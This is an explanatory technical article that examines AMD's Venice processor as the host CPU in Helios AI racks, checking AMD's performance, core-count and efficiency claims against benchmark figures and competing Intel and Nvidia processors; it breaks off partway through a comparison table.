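Venice is the host processor in AMD's AI racks until Verano arrives in the second half of 2027. The accelerators do nearly all the arithmetic, but they can't run an operating system, read files or schedule users' requests, so the host processor does this work.

### What a host processor does

When someone sends a question to a chatbot, the software on the host:

1. receives the text over the network and splits it into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model works with;
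2. chooses which of the waiting requests the accelerators will process together;
3. launches the work by sending the accelerators a list of calculations and the memory addresses of the data;
4. collects the new token for each request, turns it back into text, sends it to the user and prepares the next round.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for every token of the answer. During training, the host also reads examples from storage, unpacks and shuffles them, and regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model.

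Some of this work, such as splitting thousands of texts into tokens, spreads easily over many cores. Choosing and launching the next batch often happens on a single thread, which extra cores don't speed up, and the accelerators may have to wait for it. Suppose each round takes 10 milliseconds on the accelerators plus 1 millisecond on one host thread. With accelerators four times as fast, the round takes 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 milliseconds, and the host's share rises from 9 to 29 percent. Replacing a 4.1 GHz core with a 5 GHz one then cuts the host's part to 0.82 milliseconds and makes the whole rack 5 percent faster.

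Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, puts the price of a rack at $5 million to $5.5 million, so a gain of 5 percent is worth having. The real gain is often smaller than in this example, because good serving software prepares the next round while the accelerators are still busy with the current one.

In tests of the previous generation, Turin, servers with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators produced the first token of an answer 13 percent sooner on average with a Turin host than with an Intel Xeon 6960P, and 36 percent sooner in the best case, according to StorageReview. Turin's host models reach 5 GHz, which is 28 percent higher than the comparable Xeon's 3.9 GHz. The two processors also differ in other ways, so clock speed may not explain the whole gain.

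In its July slides, AMD divides its range along these lines, recommending high-frequency cores and fast I/O for host nodes, and as many cores per watt as possible for servers that run AI agents.

### Inside the rack

A Helios rack is 1.2 metres wide and 1.3 metres deep. It uses a format called Open Rack Wide, which AMD helped Meta develop. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* describes two banks of nine compute trays with six switch trays between them. The rack draws 225 to 245 kilowatts, and about 385 litres of coolant flow through it every minute.

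Each of the 18 compute trays has one Venice and four MI455X accelerators, so the rack has 72 accelerators. Each accelerator has 432 GB of HBM4, memory that sits in stacks right beside the compute dies, and a peak rate of 40.26 petaflops at FP4, a format that stores each number in only four bits. The totals AMD advertises follow directly:

72 × 432 GB = 31,104 GB, or about 31 TB of HBM4

72 × 40.26 petaflops = 2,899 petaflops, or about 2.9 exaflops

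An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The 2.9 exaflops is a theoretical peak. AMD measured about 20 petaflops on a single MI455X, using the matrix shape that suits the chip best. At that rate, 72 of them would reach about 1.4 exaflops.

The host has much less memory than the accelerators it serves. In AMD's reference design, each Venice processor has sixteen 64 GB modules, for a total of 1 TB per tray and 18 TB per rack. The modules are ordinary RDIMMs, which limit each processor to 1,024 GB/s instead of the 1.6 TB/s that ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) gives. With the largest modules now available, a tray can hold 4 TB.

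Three networks run through a tray, and two of them bypass the processor. The first, which AMD calls scale-up, joins all 72 accelerators through the switch trays so that each can read the others' memory. The second, scale-out, links racks to each other through up to 12 network cards per tray, which AMD attaches directly to the accelerators. The third goes through Venice and uses one 400-gigabit card to connect the tray to the rest of the data centre, bringing in users' requests and training data. The tray's five solid-state drives also connect to the processor.

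### The link between processor and accelerators

Each MI455X has its own link to the host. Earlier AMD systems used an ordinary PCIe connection for this. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026) reports that AMD has replaced it with a 16-lane Infinity Fabric link that carries 256 GB/s, counting both directions. The new link is coherent, meaning the hardware keeps the processor and the accelerator from working with outdated copies of each other's data. With plain PCIe, software has to do this.

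George Cozma of Chips and Cheese suggested to StorageReview that the link uses the processor's PCIe 6 circuits with a different protocol. The bandwidth figures support this, because 16 lanes of PCIe 6 also carry 128 GB/s in each direction, or 256 GB/s in total. AMD's white paper on the accelerator lists 64 gigabits per second for each lane of the link, the same rate as PCIe 6.

This explains the "2.0x CPU to GPU bandwidth" in AMD's Helios brochure and the part of Su's January statement about doubled GPU bandwidth. The previous accelerator, the MI355X, used PCIe 5, so the doubling comes entirely from the faster lanes.

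Even so, the link to the host is the slowest of the accelerator's main connections:

| An MI455X exchanges data with | Peak bandwidth |
|---|---|
| Its own HBM4 | 23,300 GB/s |
| Other accelerators in the rack | 1,800 GB/s each way |
| Other racks | 300 GB/s each way |
| Its Venice host | 128 GB/s each way |

An accelerator can read its own HBM4 memory 182 times as fast as it can receive data from the host. AI software therefore keeps the model in HBM4 whenever it fits, and uses the host link mainly for small commands, new input and data that HBM4 has no room for.

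The most common overflow is the KV cache, the intermediate results a language model keeps for each conversation to avoid reprocessing earlier text. With long conversations and many users, these caches can outgrow the HBM4. Helios can then move some of them to the host's memory or drives and fetch them back when users reply. Fetching 10 GB takes 78 milliseconds at 128 GB/s, compared with 156 milliseconds over PCIe 5.

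Four links at full speed move 512 GB/s in each direction. The reference tray's RDIMMs can supply twice that, so the links, not the modules, limit reads from host memory. Loading a model over the data-centre network is far slower, because a 400-gigabit card delivers only 50 GB/s to the whole tray. Filling the HBM4 of all four accelerators that way takes at least 35 seconds.

Nvidia's competing rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has a much faster host link. Each Vera processor serves two accelerators over a 1.8 TB/s connection, counting both directions. If the two share it equally, each gets 900 GB/s, about 3.5 times as much as an MI455X. StorageReview, citing SemiAnalysis, notes that Nvidia's link also has to carry the traffic between racks, because the network cards connect to Vera. However, an Nvidia accelerator can read from drives attached to its network card without involving the processor,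 which an MI455X can't do.

### 4,600 cores or 1,728

ServeTheHome reported in January that a Helios rack has 4,608 CPU cores, and AMD's July slides round this to 4,600. With 18 processors, the figure requires the 256-core version of Venice. Yet the compute tray AMD presented at the July event has a 96-core processor:

18 × 256 = 4,608 cores

18 × 96 = 1,728 cores

There is good evidence that the Venice processor in the Helios reference tray has 96 cores. StorageReview and ITPro both describe it as a high-frequency 96-core part, and Chips and Cheese lists one 96-core EPYC 9006 per tray.

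StorageReview's separate article on Venice identifies the chip as the EPYC 9G76, a version of the 96-core host processor made for Helios. The article took its model names from AMD's footnotes, but the endnotes to AMD's keynote slides mention only a "96c HF processor". Itdaily lists the 9G76's maximum clock speed as 4.8 GHz, while StorageReview gives 5 GHz for the processor in the tray, which is the figure for the standard 9686F. Both chips have 96 full Zen 6 cores.

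Both totals can be correct because the tray uses a standard SP7 socket. AMD confirmed to StorageReview that any SP7 model of Venice fits in the tray without Helios-specific changes. The reference design has 1,728 cores, and customers can choose up to 4,608. AMD's slide gives the higher number without a note that it requires a different processor from the one in the reference tray.

The choice affects more than the core count:

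| | 96-core EPYC 9G76 | 256-core EPYC 9996 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores in the rack | 1,728 | 4,608 |
| Cores per accelerator | 24 | 64 |
| Maximum clock | 4.8 GHz | 4.1 GHz |
| Rated power of all 18 processors | 9.0 kW | 10.8 kW |
| PCIe lanes left after the accelerator links | 64 | 32 |

The extra 1.8 kilowatts is not an obstacle, since it is less than 1 percent of the rack's draw, but the number of lanes could be. If Cozma is right, the four links use 64 lanes. AMD lists 128 lanes for the 96-core 9686F but only 96 for the 9996, which would leave the 9996 with 32. Five drives with four lanes each would take 20 of those. A 400-gigabit card could run on eight of the last 12 at PCIe 6 speed, but not at PCIe 5 speed.

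The discrepancy also changes how Helios compares with Nvidia's rack, which has 36 Vera processors with 88 cores each, or 3,168 cores in total. Helios has 45 percent more cores than Nvidia's rack if it uses the 256-core Venice and 45 percent fewer if it uses the 96-core version.

It is harder to establish which processor customers receive. AMD's product page for Helios, *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, calls the rack a reference design and "not a product for sale". Server makers build their own versions from it, and large customers can order changes. Sina's *AMD苏姿丰：Helios机架已落地五大AI巨头 第四季度将启动交付放量* (2026), a Chinese report from November on the first racks in use, repeats the figure of 4,600 cores in a list of general specifications. The same list gives the rack's HBM4 bandwidth as 1.4 PB/s, while AMD's July figure is 1.7 PB/s, so the list is probably old and is weak evidence about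 the racks themselves. Unless a customer or server maker specifies another model, 1,728 cores is the better assumption.

### The claim of 1.8 times as many tokens

In a July slide, AMD claimed that accelerators running "frontier models", the largest and most capable ones, produce up to 1.8 times as many tokens per second with a Venice host as with a Turin host. AMD didn't test a frontier model, a Helios rack or a Venice processor to get the figure.

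According to the endnote, AMD used a two-socket server with the EPYC 9575F, a Turin processor, and one Nvidia B200. It ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) take up about 61 GB. AMD deliberately left some of the weights in the host's memory, so the accelerator had to fetch them over PCIe 5 while it worked. Each run had 1,024 input tokens and 256 output tokens, and AMD took the median of three runs.

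| Weights left in host memory | Tokens per second | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 6 GB | 148.4 | 6.7 ms |
| 9 GB | 114.8 | 8.7 ms |
| 12 GB | 93.8 | 10.7 ms |
| 20 GB | 61.7 | 16.2 ms |

The PCIe link ran at 89 to 95 percent of its maximum, while the host's memory stayed below 10 percent of its own. AMD concluded that the link was the bottleneck and calculated what would happen if PCIe 6 doubled its speed. The endnote doesn't give the formula, but the usual one for speeding up part of a job reproduces the result. If transfers take up a share p of the time and become twice as fast, then

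speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ 2)

This gives 1.80 for p = 0.89 and 1.90 for p = 0.95. AMD's range is 1.8 to 1.9, which it describes as a ceiling.

The measured speeds suggest a smaller speed-up. If transfers took nine tenths of the time with 6 GB in host memory, leaving 20 GB there should make each token take about 3.1 times as long, but it took only 2.4 times as long. A straight line fitted to the results gives a fixed time of about 2.7 milliseconds per token, plus 0.68 milliseconds for each gigabyte left in host memory. Halving only the time per gigabyte gives a speed-up of 1.4 times at 6 GB and 1.7 times at 20 GB. This is a rough check, because the data moved for each token may not grow in exact proportion to the weights left in host memory. Only a test with a real PCIe 6 link can show which estimate is closer.

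The bigger limitation is that few customers would run this model this way. A single MI455X has enough memory to hold all 61 GB seven times over, so it wouldn't need to fetch any weights from the host. StorageReview concludes that the 1.8 figure applies to one pattern of use that depends on the link and isn't guaranteed for every model. The claim is most relevant to servers whose accelerators have too little memory for the model.

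The processor itself contributed little in the same test. AMD also ran the test with Intel's Xeon 6960P as host, using the same accelerator and PCIe 5 speed. Turin was 9 percent faster with 9 GB in host memory and 14 percent faster with 12 GB. With a single accelerator, host memory bandwidth had almost no influence on this result, although AMD promotes Venice in its July release as a host with the "speed and memory bandwidth to keep accelerators fully fed".

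### Who has ordered Helios

Zacks reports that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to build 6 gigawatts of computing capacity with AMD accelerators, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. Oracle planned a cluster of 50,000 accelerators in Helios racks, starting in the third quarter of 2026. With one Venice processor for every four accelerators, that cluster would need 12,500 Venice chips.

AMD named more customers at the July launch. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X accelerators in Helios racks, and describes a version for Meta, which is designing it with AMD for gigawatt-scale use. *Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet* (Singal, 2026) lists Microsoft as another early customer. DataCentreNews UK adds HUMAIN, Tensorwave, Vultr and Cirrascale.

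A gigawatt would power about 4,100 to 4,400 Helios racks if the racks used all of it:

1,000,000 kW ÷ 245 kW = 4,082 racks

1,000,000 kW ÷ 225 kW = 4,444 racks

That many racks contain 73,000 to 80,000 Venice processors. The number per gigawatt is lower in practice because cooling and other equipment also need power. OpenAI's later gigawatts may use AMD's next generations of accelerators and host processors.

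### What AMD had delivered by December 2026

In November 2025, AMD said it expected Helios systems from the third quarter of 2026 (AMD, 2025). At the July launch, it said the racks were in full production and would ship within months (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026).

According to Sina, Su said on AMD's November 3 earnings call that volume shipments of the MI455X had begun in the third quarter and that the first Helios racks were running models and other workloads at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. These deliveries were roughly on schedule.

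These were the first racks, and Sina doesn't report how many there were. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑* (박, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Meta was still testing early systems. A few test racks would be a tiny part of a gigawatt-scale order.

Larger deliveries depend partly on server makers. Su expected Lenovo, HPE, Dell and Supermicro to start shipping Helios systems in the fourth quarter as production increased. On December 2, EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* (2026) still described HPE's racks as planned for 2026, with a switch that HPE's Juniper division designed with Broadcom.

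AMD also sells host processors for AI servers outside Helios. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that Su told analysts AMD had won major "head node" (host processor) deployments with several of the largest model developers.

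## The claims of 70 percent more performance and 30 percent more threads

Both percentages that Wccftech reported for Venice in January come from a slide that Dan McNamara, who runs AMD's server processor business, presented at the company's financial analyst day on November 11, 2025. The slide lists Venice at more than 1.7 times Turin's "Performance & Efficiency" and more than 1.3 times its "Thread Density".

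According to its small print, AMD based the 70 percent figure on the integer part of SPECrate 2017, comparing two-socket servers with the top model of each generation. The Turin scores were measured, while the Venice scores were "AMD internal estimates" that could still change. A footnote defines efficiency as the projected score divided by the processor's rated power (TDP).

AMD was running samples of Venice by April 2025, but a projection can also include speed that engineers expect from later chips, firmware and compilers. In June 2025 AMD promised "up to" 70 percent more performance, and by November it was giving 70 percent as a minimum.

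### Threads per processor and threads per rack

"Density" suggests threads per unit of space, but AMD simply counts the threads on one processor:

512 ÷ 384 = 1.33

The core counts, 256 and 192, have the same ratio because both processors run two threads per core. In the endnotes to its July slides, AMD describes the figure as support for vCPUs. A vCPU, or virtual CPU, is the unit in which cloud companies rent out processors, and on these chips it is usually one thread. A cloud company can fit 48 eight-vCPU machines on the largest Turin and 64 on the largest Venice.

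The claim of 30 percent more threads is therefore correct for the top models but not for the rest of the range. A customer who replaces the 128-core EPYC 9755 with the 128-core EPYC 9756 gets no extra threads.

A rack of Venice processors doesn't always have a third more threads either, because power and cooling limit how many processors fit. AMD's July endnotes list a Supermicro rack with 192 of the largest Turins, or 36,864 cores. AMD's slide on racks with the 256-core Venice shows totals from 24,576 to 49,152 cores, depending on the server maker's design.

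The densest of these racks, from GIGABYTE, also holds 192 processors and so has 1.33 times the cores of the Turin rack. AMD puts the GIGABYTE rack's power draw at 269 kilowatts and the Turin rack's at 144, a 40 percent increase in power per core. The two racks come from different makers, so the processors may account for only part of that difference.

A Supermicro rack with the 400-watt EPYC 9956 has 43,008 cores and draws 137 kilowatts. That is 17 percent more cores than the Turin rack for 5 percent less power. (AMD lists 144 processors for this rack, which would make only 36,864 cores. Its 42 trays of four processors make 168, which fits the higher total.)

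### How much faster each core is

Dividing the performance claim by the increase in cores gives the gain per core:

1.7 ÷ 1.33 = 1.28

In AMD's November projection, adding cores therefore contributed slightly more than making each core faster. The 28 percent covers everything that helps a core on a fully loaded processor, including more instructions per clock, a higher clock speed, a larger cache and faster memory.

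A cloud company that rents out all 512 threads gets the full 1.7 times the performance, but a customer who rents eight vCPUs gets only 28 percent more than from eight vCPUs on the older processor.

The result holds only for a fully loaded processor. SPECrate doesn't measure performance when few cores are busy, which lets each one run at a higher clock speed and use more of the shared cache.

Cores also get slower as their number rises, including within the Venice range. AMD's July endnotes give estimated SPECrate 2017 integer scores for single processors with 96 and 128 cores. For the 256-core model, the table uses half of AMD's estimate for two processors.

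| Venice model | Score | Score per core |
|---|---|---|
| 96 cores | 1,350 | 14.1 |
| 128 cores | 1,565 | 12.2 |
| 256 cores | 2,450 | 9.6 |

Doubling the number of cores raises the score by 57 percent, so performance per core falls. Tom's Hardware suspected a drop like this in July, when it noticed that AMD had switched to a 128-core model to compare per-core performance. The 256-core estimate benefits from a newer compiler, so the real drop per core may be slightly larger.

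### Performance and efficiency are separate claims

By AMD's definition, the gain in efficiency is the gain in performance divided by the increase in rated power. Both gains can be exactly 1.7 only if the power rating stays the same, but AMD raised the top model's rating from 500 to 600 watts:

600 ÷ 500 = 1.2

1.7 ÷ 1.2 = 1.42

At 600 watts, Venice would need 2.04 times Turin's score to be 1.7 times as efficient. AMD's own estimate in July was a gain of only 1.49 times, from 2.740 points per watt for the EPYC 9965 to 4.083 for the EPYC 9996.

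The efficiency half of the November claim therefore doesn't hold for the launched top model. Perhaps AMD still planned a 500-watt rating when it made the slide. It may also have expected a higher score than it estimated in July.

The EPYC 9956 could still come close to the original promise, since it has the same 256 cores but a 400-watt rating. To be 1.7 times as efficient as the largest Turin, it needs

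1.7 × 400 ÷ 500 = 1.36

times Turin's score, which is about three quarters of what AMD estimates for the 9996. The 9956 has two thirds of the 9996's power, and by the rule that power grows with the cube of clock speed, that is enough for 87 percent of the speed. The target looks reachable. But a customer who chooses this model for its efficiency would probably give up the 1.7 times performance, so the two halves of the claim would hold for different processors.

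All these figures are based on power ratings. A processor can draw less than its rating, and a server also needs power for memory, fans and network cards.

### The 1.4 and the 1.7 on AMD's July slide

AMD's July slide shows Venice at 1.4 times Turin's performance per watt for general-purpose servers. The result of the SPECrate calculation would round to 1.5, so the slide probably uses another method.

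The best match is AMD's model of a rack limited to 100 kilowatts. In a published description of its methods, AMD estimates how much power each server uses and how many servers fit within the limit. The July endnotes list six workloads for this model: SPECrate 2017, server-side Java, the web server NGINX, the Redis and Memcached data stores, and a transaction database. AMD combines the results with a geometric mean.

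In June, AMD had used a 100-kilowatt rack to compare both of its processors with Nvidia's Vera. Wccftech's *AMD Says EPYC Turin Already Crushes NVIDIA Vera by 2.37x* puts Turin's lead at 2.37 times and Venice's at more than 3.3 times. Dividing one by the other gives

3.3 ÷ 2.37 = 1.39

which rounds to the 1.4 on the slide. AMD doesn't connect the two figures explicitly, but the agreement is close.

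A calculation for whole servers can give a higher or lower result than one for processors alone. Suppose a two-socket Turin server uses 1,000 watts for its processors and 600 for everything else. A Venice server uses 1,200 watts for its processors. If the rest stays at 600 watts, total power rises by only 12.5 percent, and a server with 1.79 times the performance is 1.59 times as efficient. If the additional and faster memory modules raise the rest to 800 watts, total power rises by 25 percent and the gain falls to 1.43 times. (The power figures here are invented.)

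The same slide shows 1.7 times as many AI agents per watt as Turin. AMD didn't run agents to get this number. According to the endnotes, AMD used the number of threads as a stand-in for the number of agents and divided it by the power rating:

Venice: 512 ÷ 400 = 1.28 threads per watt

Turin: 384 ÷ 500 = 0.77 threads per watt

The 400-watt 9956 has 1.67 times as many threads per watt as Turin, but the 600-watt 9996 has only 1.11 times as many. These ratios count all threads equally, regardless of their speed.

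The large "up to" figures on the slide compare Venice with Intel, and the comparison with Turin is in the bars. For tokens per second in AI servers, the large figure is 1.8 times, but Venice appears from the bars to be 1.6 times as fast as Turin, less than the endnote's projection of 1.8 to 1.9 times.

### Which Turin score to compare with

At the July launch, AMD raised the overall performance claim to 1.8 times. The slide labels it an estimate for "SPECint 2026", but the endnotes that list scores for both generations use the 2017 suite. There AMD estimates 4,900 points for two EPYC 9996 processors and gives 2,740 for two EPYC 9965s:

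4,900 ÷ 2,740 = 1.79

AMD used a newer version of its own compiler for Venice, AOCC 6.0 instead of 5.0. A compiler turns source code into processor instructions, and a better one can make the same program run faster on the same chip. Part of the 1.79 may therefore come from software that would also help Turin. AMD describes the scores as projections or measurements for each product's launch date, so it seems to have compared Venice in 2026 with Turin as it was in 2024.

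Another July endnote has a much higher score for Turin. The best published result for two EPYC 9965s was 3,240, and Venice's lead over that is only 1.51 times. AMD's documents contain several other scores for the same pair of processors:

| SPECrate 2017 integer score of two EPYC 9965s | Origin | Venice's 4,900 compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,160 | AMD's estimate for a reference system with Ubuntu 22.04 | 2.27 times |
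| 2,740 | AMD's July 2026 comparison | 1.79 times |
| 3,100 | Published result from late 2024 | 1.58 times |
| 3,230 | Best published result by October 2025 | 1.52 times |
| 3,240 | Best published result by July 2026 | 1.51 times |

The lowest score comes from a footnote on AMD's general EPYC page. The highest score for the same processor is 50 percent higher. A buyer who sees only the multiple can't tell which of these scores AMD used.

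Server makers tune their systems for published results, choosing compiler options, firmware settings and cooling that suit the benchmark. One setting, which AMD calls determinism, either keeps every processor of a given model at about the same speed (performance determinism) or lets each use the full power limit, so that better chips run faster (power determinism). AMD used performance determinism for both scores in its July comparison, which makes the comparison more even but usually gives lower scores than a tuned system would reach.

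For the same reason, 1.51 probably understates Venice's lead. It compares a tuned Turin server with AMD's estimate for Venice, and server makers may get more than 4,900 from Venice once they have tuned it too. The 1.79 figure compares results with more similar settings but different compilers. The ratio for equally tuned servers could fall between the two.

The November 2025 claim has the same problem. AMD based it on Turin measurements from the end of October, but gave no scores. On October 24, the best published score was 3,230, and 1.7 times that is 5,491, well above the 4,900 that AMD estimated in July. With a Venice score of 4,900, the claim works only if Turin's score was below

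4,900 ÷ 1.7 = 2,882

AMD therefore either used one of its own lower Turin measurements or expected more from Venice in November than it did in July.

### Results on the 2026 suite

SPEC's 2026 suite provides a partial check because it has a published score for Turin. SPEC (2026) lists a February result for a server with two EPYC 9965s. The tester ran 768 copies of each program at once, one per thread, and the integer score was 1,210. Scores for individual programs ranged from 684 for the compression program zstd to 3,010 for the chess engine Stockfish.

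In its July endnotes, AMD estimated 2,070 for two EPYC 9996s:

2,070 ÷ 1,210 = 1.71

This is almost exactly the November claim, and the gain per core is again 28 percent. AMD used GCC 15.2, a free general-purpose compiler, for its Venice estimate. Published results often use a compiler tuned for the processor. If the Turin result did, Venice's lead with the same compiler on both processors would be larger than 1.71 times.

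In September, the Russian news site 3DNews reported a 78 percent gain on this suite, citing AMD's architecture paper. With a Venice score of 2,070, that gain implies a Turin score of 1,163, only 4 percent below the published result. The higher figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Venice became faster between July and September.

In the same July endnotes, AMD estimates a score of 1,210 for two 96-core high-frequency Venice processors, which use full cores. Two 192-core Turins have the same published score, so half as many Venice cores would do the same work. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD also assumed 600 watts for this 96-core model, but the 9686F on sale is rated at 500 watts, so the standard model should score slightly lower.

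A published result for Venice would test the 70 percent claim better than any of these estimates. A server with two EPYC 9996s would have to score at least 2,057 to beat the February result by 70 percent.

### AMD's workload tests

The integer programs in SPECrate 2026 include the small database engine SQLite but no web server. In July, AMD tested a web server and three database systems, along with other software that AI agents use. Tom's Hardware pointed out that these were concrete results, while the figures AMD had released a few weeks earlier were extrapolations.

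AMD's set of tests follows a request through an AI agent's work, apart from the large language model itself, which normally runs on accelerators:

- NGINX, a web server, answers as many requests as possible from a program that generates traffic.
- TPCx-AI runs complete AI tasks, and the score is the number of use cases per minute.
- FAISS searches a collection of vectors (lists of numbers that represent texts or images) for those most similar to a query.
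- The database test combines MySQL, Redis and MongoDB in virtual machines with 32 vCPUs each.
- The last test replays commands that AI agents issued in earlier sessions, such as searching files, compressing data, encrypting it and editing images.

For the last test, AMD gave tasks to a large AI model, recorded the commands it used and turned them into fixed scripts. Five kinds of session then ran side by side for 180 seconds at a time. AMD added sessions until total throughput stopped rising.

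Each server had one processor and ran the same version of Ubuntu Linux. AMD designed the tests so that network and disk speed would not affect the results. The Turin servers had 6,400 MT/s memory and the Venice server had 8,000 MT/s RDIMMs. The table shows the results from July 11 for all five processors, including Graviton5, an Arm processor that Amazon designed for its own cloud.

| Test | Xeon 6980P, 128 cores | Graviton5, 192 cores | EPYC 9755, 128 cores | EPYC 9965, 192 cores | EPYC 9996, 256 cores |
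|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGINX, million requests per second | 10.2 | 15.3 | 17.9 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| TPCx-AI, use cases per minute | 1,750 | 2,445 | 2,704 | 3,459 | 5,983 |
| FAISS, thousand searches per second | 316 | 119 | 369 | 472 | 751 |
| Databases, combined score in millions | 2.28 | 2.98 | 2.55 | 3.87 | 6.05 |
| Agent commands, combined score | 1.78 | 2.51 | 2.32 | 2.97 | 4.45 |

The geometric mean of the five gains over the 192-core Turin is 1.50 times. It is 2.01 times over the 128-core Turin, which has half as many cores as the EPYC 9996. On average, a compact core in the EPYC 9996 therefore does about as much work under full load as a full Zen 5 core.

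AMD's description of the TPCx-AI stage also mentions a tokenizer test and a small language model, but the results in its footnotes for that stage come only from TPCx-AI.

AMD's July slides add six tests with results for both Venice and the EPYC 9965. AMD ran five of them on July 20, again with a single processor, and the sixth, a language-model test, on June 26 with two processors. The next table ranks all eleven tests by Venice's gain and divides each gain by 1.33 to show the change per core.

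| Test | Date in 2026 | Gain | Gain per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGINX | July 11 | 1.18 | 0.89 |
| OpenSSL encryption | July 20 | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| Agent commands | July 11 | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| FFmpeg video encoding | July 20 | 1.53 | 1.15 |
| NGINX | July 20 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Databases, combined | July 11 | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| FAISS | July 11 | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| Redis | July 20 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| MySQL | July 20 | 1.62 | 1.22 |
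| TPCx-AI | July 11 | 1.73 | 1.30 |
| Language model in vLLM | June 26 | 1.86 | 1.39 |

Only the two AI tests reach 1.7 times Turin's performance. The median is 1.57, and AMD chose and ran the tests. At the median gain, a company could replace 100 servers based on the largest Turin with 64 based on the largest Venice, and the processors' total rated power would fall by 23 percent. At the OpenSSL gain, it would need 77 Venice servers, and rated power would fall by only 7 percent.

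### Why some programs gain more than others

NGINX appears twice in the table. Between the July 11 and July 20 tests, Turin's score rose by 2 percent and Venice's by 34 percent. The EPYC 9996 ran the same firmware version on both dates, so the chip itself probably didn't limit Venice's score in the first test.

The test setup is a more likely cause. On July 20, AMD used virtual machines and ran one copy of NGINX for every eight threads. The July 11 description mentions copies fixed to particular cores, but no virtual machines. Without them, a single operating system has to manage all 512 threads, which may wait for each other when they update the same internal records. This waiting tends to get worse with more threads, so it would affect Venice more than Turin. If this explanation is right, the 1.18 reflects software that doesn't spread well over so many threads, and 1.54 is closer to what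 the processor can do.

OpenSSL encrypts data in small blocks that fit in the nearest caches, so it gains little from a bigger L3 cache or faster memory. Its speed depends mostly on the number of cores, their clock speed and how quickly they execute encryption instructions. Venice's speedup of 1.29 times is slightly less than its increase in cores. Each core has less rated power than in Turin, which may limit clock speeds in a program that uses the arithmetic units constantly.

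The database gains are about what the core's design would suggest. AMD's figure for the improvement in instructions per clock is 20 percent for business and cloud programs, and

1.33 × 1.20 = 1.60

is close to the measured 1.57 to 1.62. For AI programs AMD's figure is 31 percent, and 1.33 × 1.31 = 1.75 is close to the 1.73 for TPCx-AI. Neither calculation includes a gain in clock speed. The base clock is 13 percent higher, but with all cores busy the two processors may have run at similar speeds.

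For FAISS, the size of the L3 cache may also matter. The test data consists of one million vectors, each compressed to 128 codes of four bits, or 64 bytes. The whole collection therefore takes up about 64 MB:

1,000,000 × 64 bytes = 64 MB

The vector data would fit in the 128 MB cache of a Venice chiplet but not in Turin's 32 MB. But AMD ran several copies of FAISS at once, and if each had its own copy of the data, they would soon fill Venice's cache too. A search also reads only some of the groups into which the index divides the vectors, which reduces the advantage of caching them all.

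The language-model test shows most clearly how memory can limit performance. AMD ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with the serving software vLLM and one thread per core. To produce each token, the processor has to read much of the model from memory. Two 128-core Turins produced 765 tokens per second. Two 192-core Turins, with 50 percent more cores and the same memory, produced 824, only 8 percent more.

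Venice raised throughput to 1,528 tokens per second, 1.86 times Turin's. Faster memory can account for most of the gain, since Venice's peak bandwidth with ordinary RDIMMs is 1.67 times Turin's. The larger cache and new cores probably supplied the rest. MRDIMMs would raise bandwidth by another 60 percent, and this test is the most likely to benefit from them.

### Outside tests in November 2026

On November 10, Tom's Hardware processor analyst Jake Roach published tests of the EPYC 9996 and the 96-core EPYC 9686F. The tests covered SPEC, Python, memory speed, compression, rendering, Java, databases, scientific computing and compilation. Two EPYC 9996s, with 1,024 threads in total, were up to 93 percent faster than the previous generation.

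This is higher than any of the gains in AMD's July tests, which peaked at 86 percent. If the comparison is with two 192-core Turins, the gain per core is

1.93 ÷ 1.33 = 1.45

A 45 percent gain per core is more than the 36 percent that a 20 percent gain in instructions per clock and the higher base clock would give together. The program that showed this gain must therefore also benefit from something else, such as the larger cache, more memory bandwidth or the new core's stronger AI performance. If the comparison were with two 128-core Turins, the 93 percent gain would be smaller than the increase in cores, which would double.

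The 93 percent is also the best result from a wide range of programs, so a buyer can't use it as an average. AMD's 1.7 times is the average of a benchmark suite. In AMD's tests, the best result was 1.86 times and the median was 1.57.

The SPEC scores in Roach's article are also labeled estimates, but testers sometimes use that label for unpublished results from a real machine. AMD's November 2025 estimate, however, was partly a projection.

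## AMD's comparisons with Nvidia Vera and Intel Xeon

Vera, the 88-core processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, uses Nvidia's own Arm core design, Olympus. Nvidia also sells Vera for servers without accelerators, where it competes directly with Venice. On June 9, 2026, six weeks before the Venice launch, AMD claimed in *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) that a 100-kilowatt rack of 256-core Venice processors would do 3.30 times the work of a Vera rack with the same power limit. AMD based the claim on a model, not a test. When AMD compared benchmark scores in July, two Venice processors did 2.24 times the work of two Veras, but less than 1.7 times as much per watt.

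### How AMD arrived at 3.3

AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) describes the calculation. A node is a server with two processors, and

rack performance = nodes that fit within 100 kW × performance of one node

AMD publishes most of its inputs as ratios. The missing ones follow from its results. Averaged over six workloads, the steps are:

1. A node with two 192-core Turins does 4.56 times the work of a Grace Superchip, an older Nvidia product that joins two 72-core processors. AMD had test results for both.
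2. AMD had no Vera to test, so it multiplied Grace's results by 1.63. Turin's lead over Vera is then 4.56 ÷ 1.63 = 2.80 times.
3. AMD estimated Venice at about 1.7 times Turin. Its results imply an average of 1.66, so a Venice node does 2.80 × 1.66 = 4.65 times the work of a Vera node.
4. A Venice node needs 1.41 times the power of a Vera node, so fewer of them fit in the rack, and 4.65 ÷ 1.41 = 3.30.

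A 100-kilowatt power budget would support 71 Vera nodes at an assumed 1,400 watts each, or 50 Venice nodes at 1,974 watts each.

AMD's results for each workload show how much of the Venice column it estimated. A Vera rack counts as 1.

| Workload | Xeon 6980P | Turin, 192 cores | Venice, 256 cores | Venice ÷ Turin |
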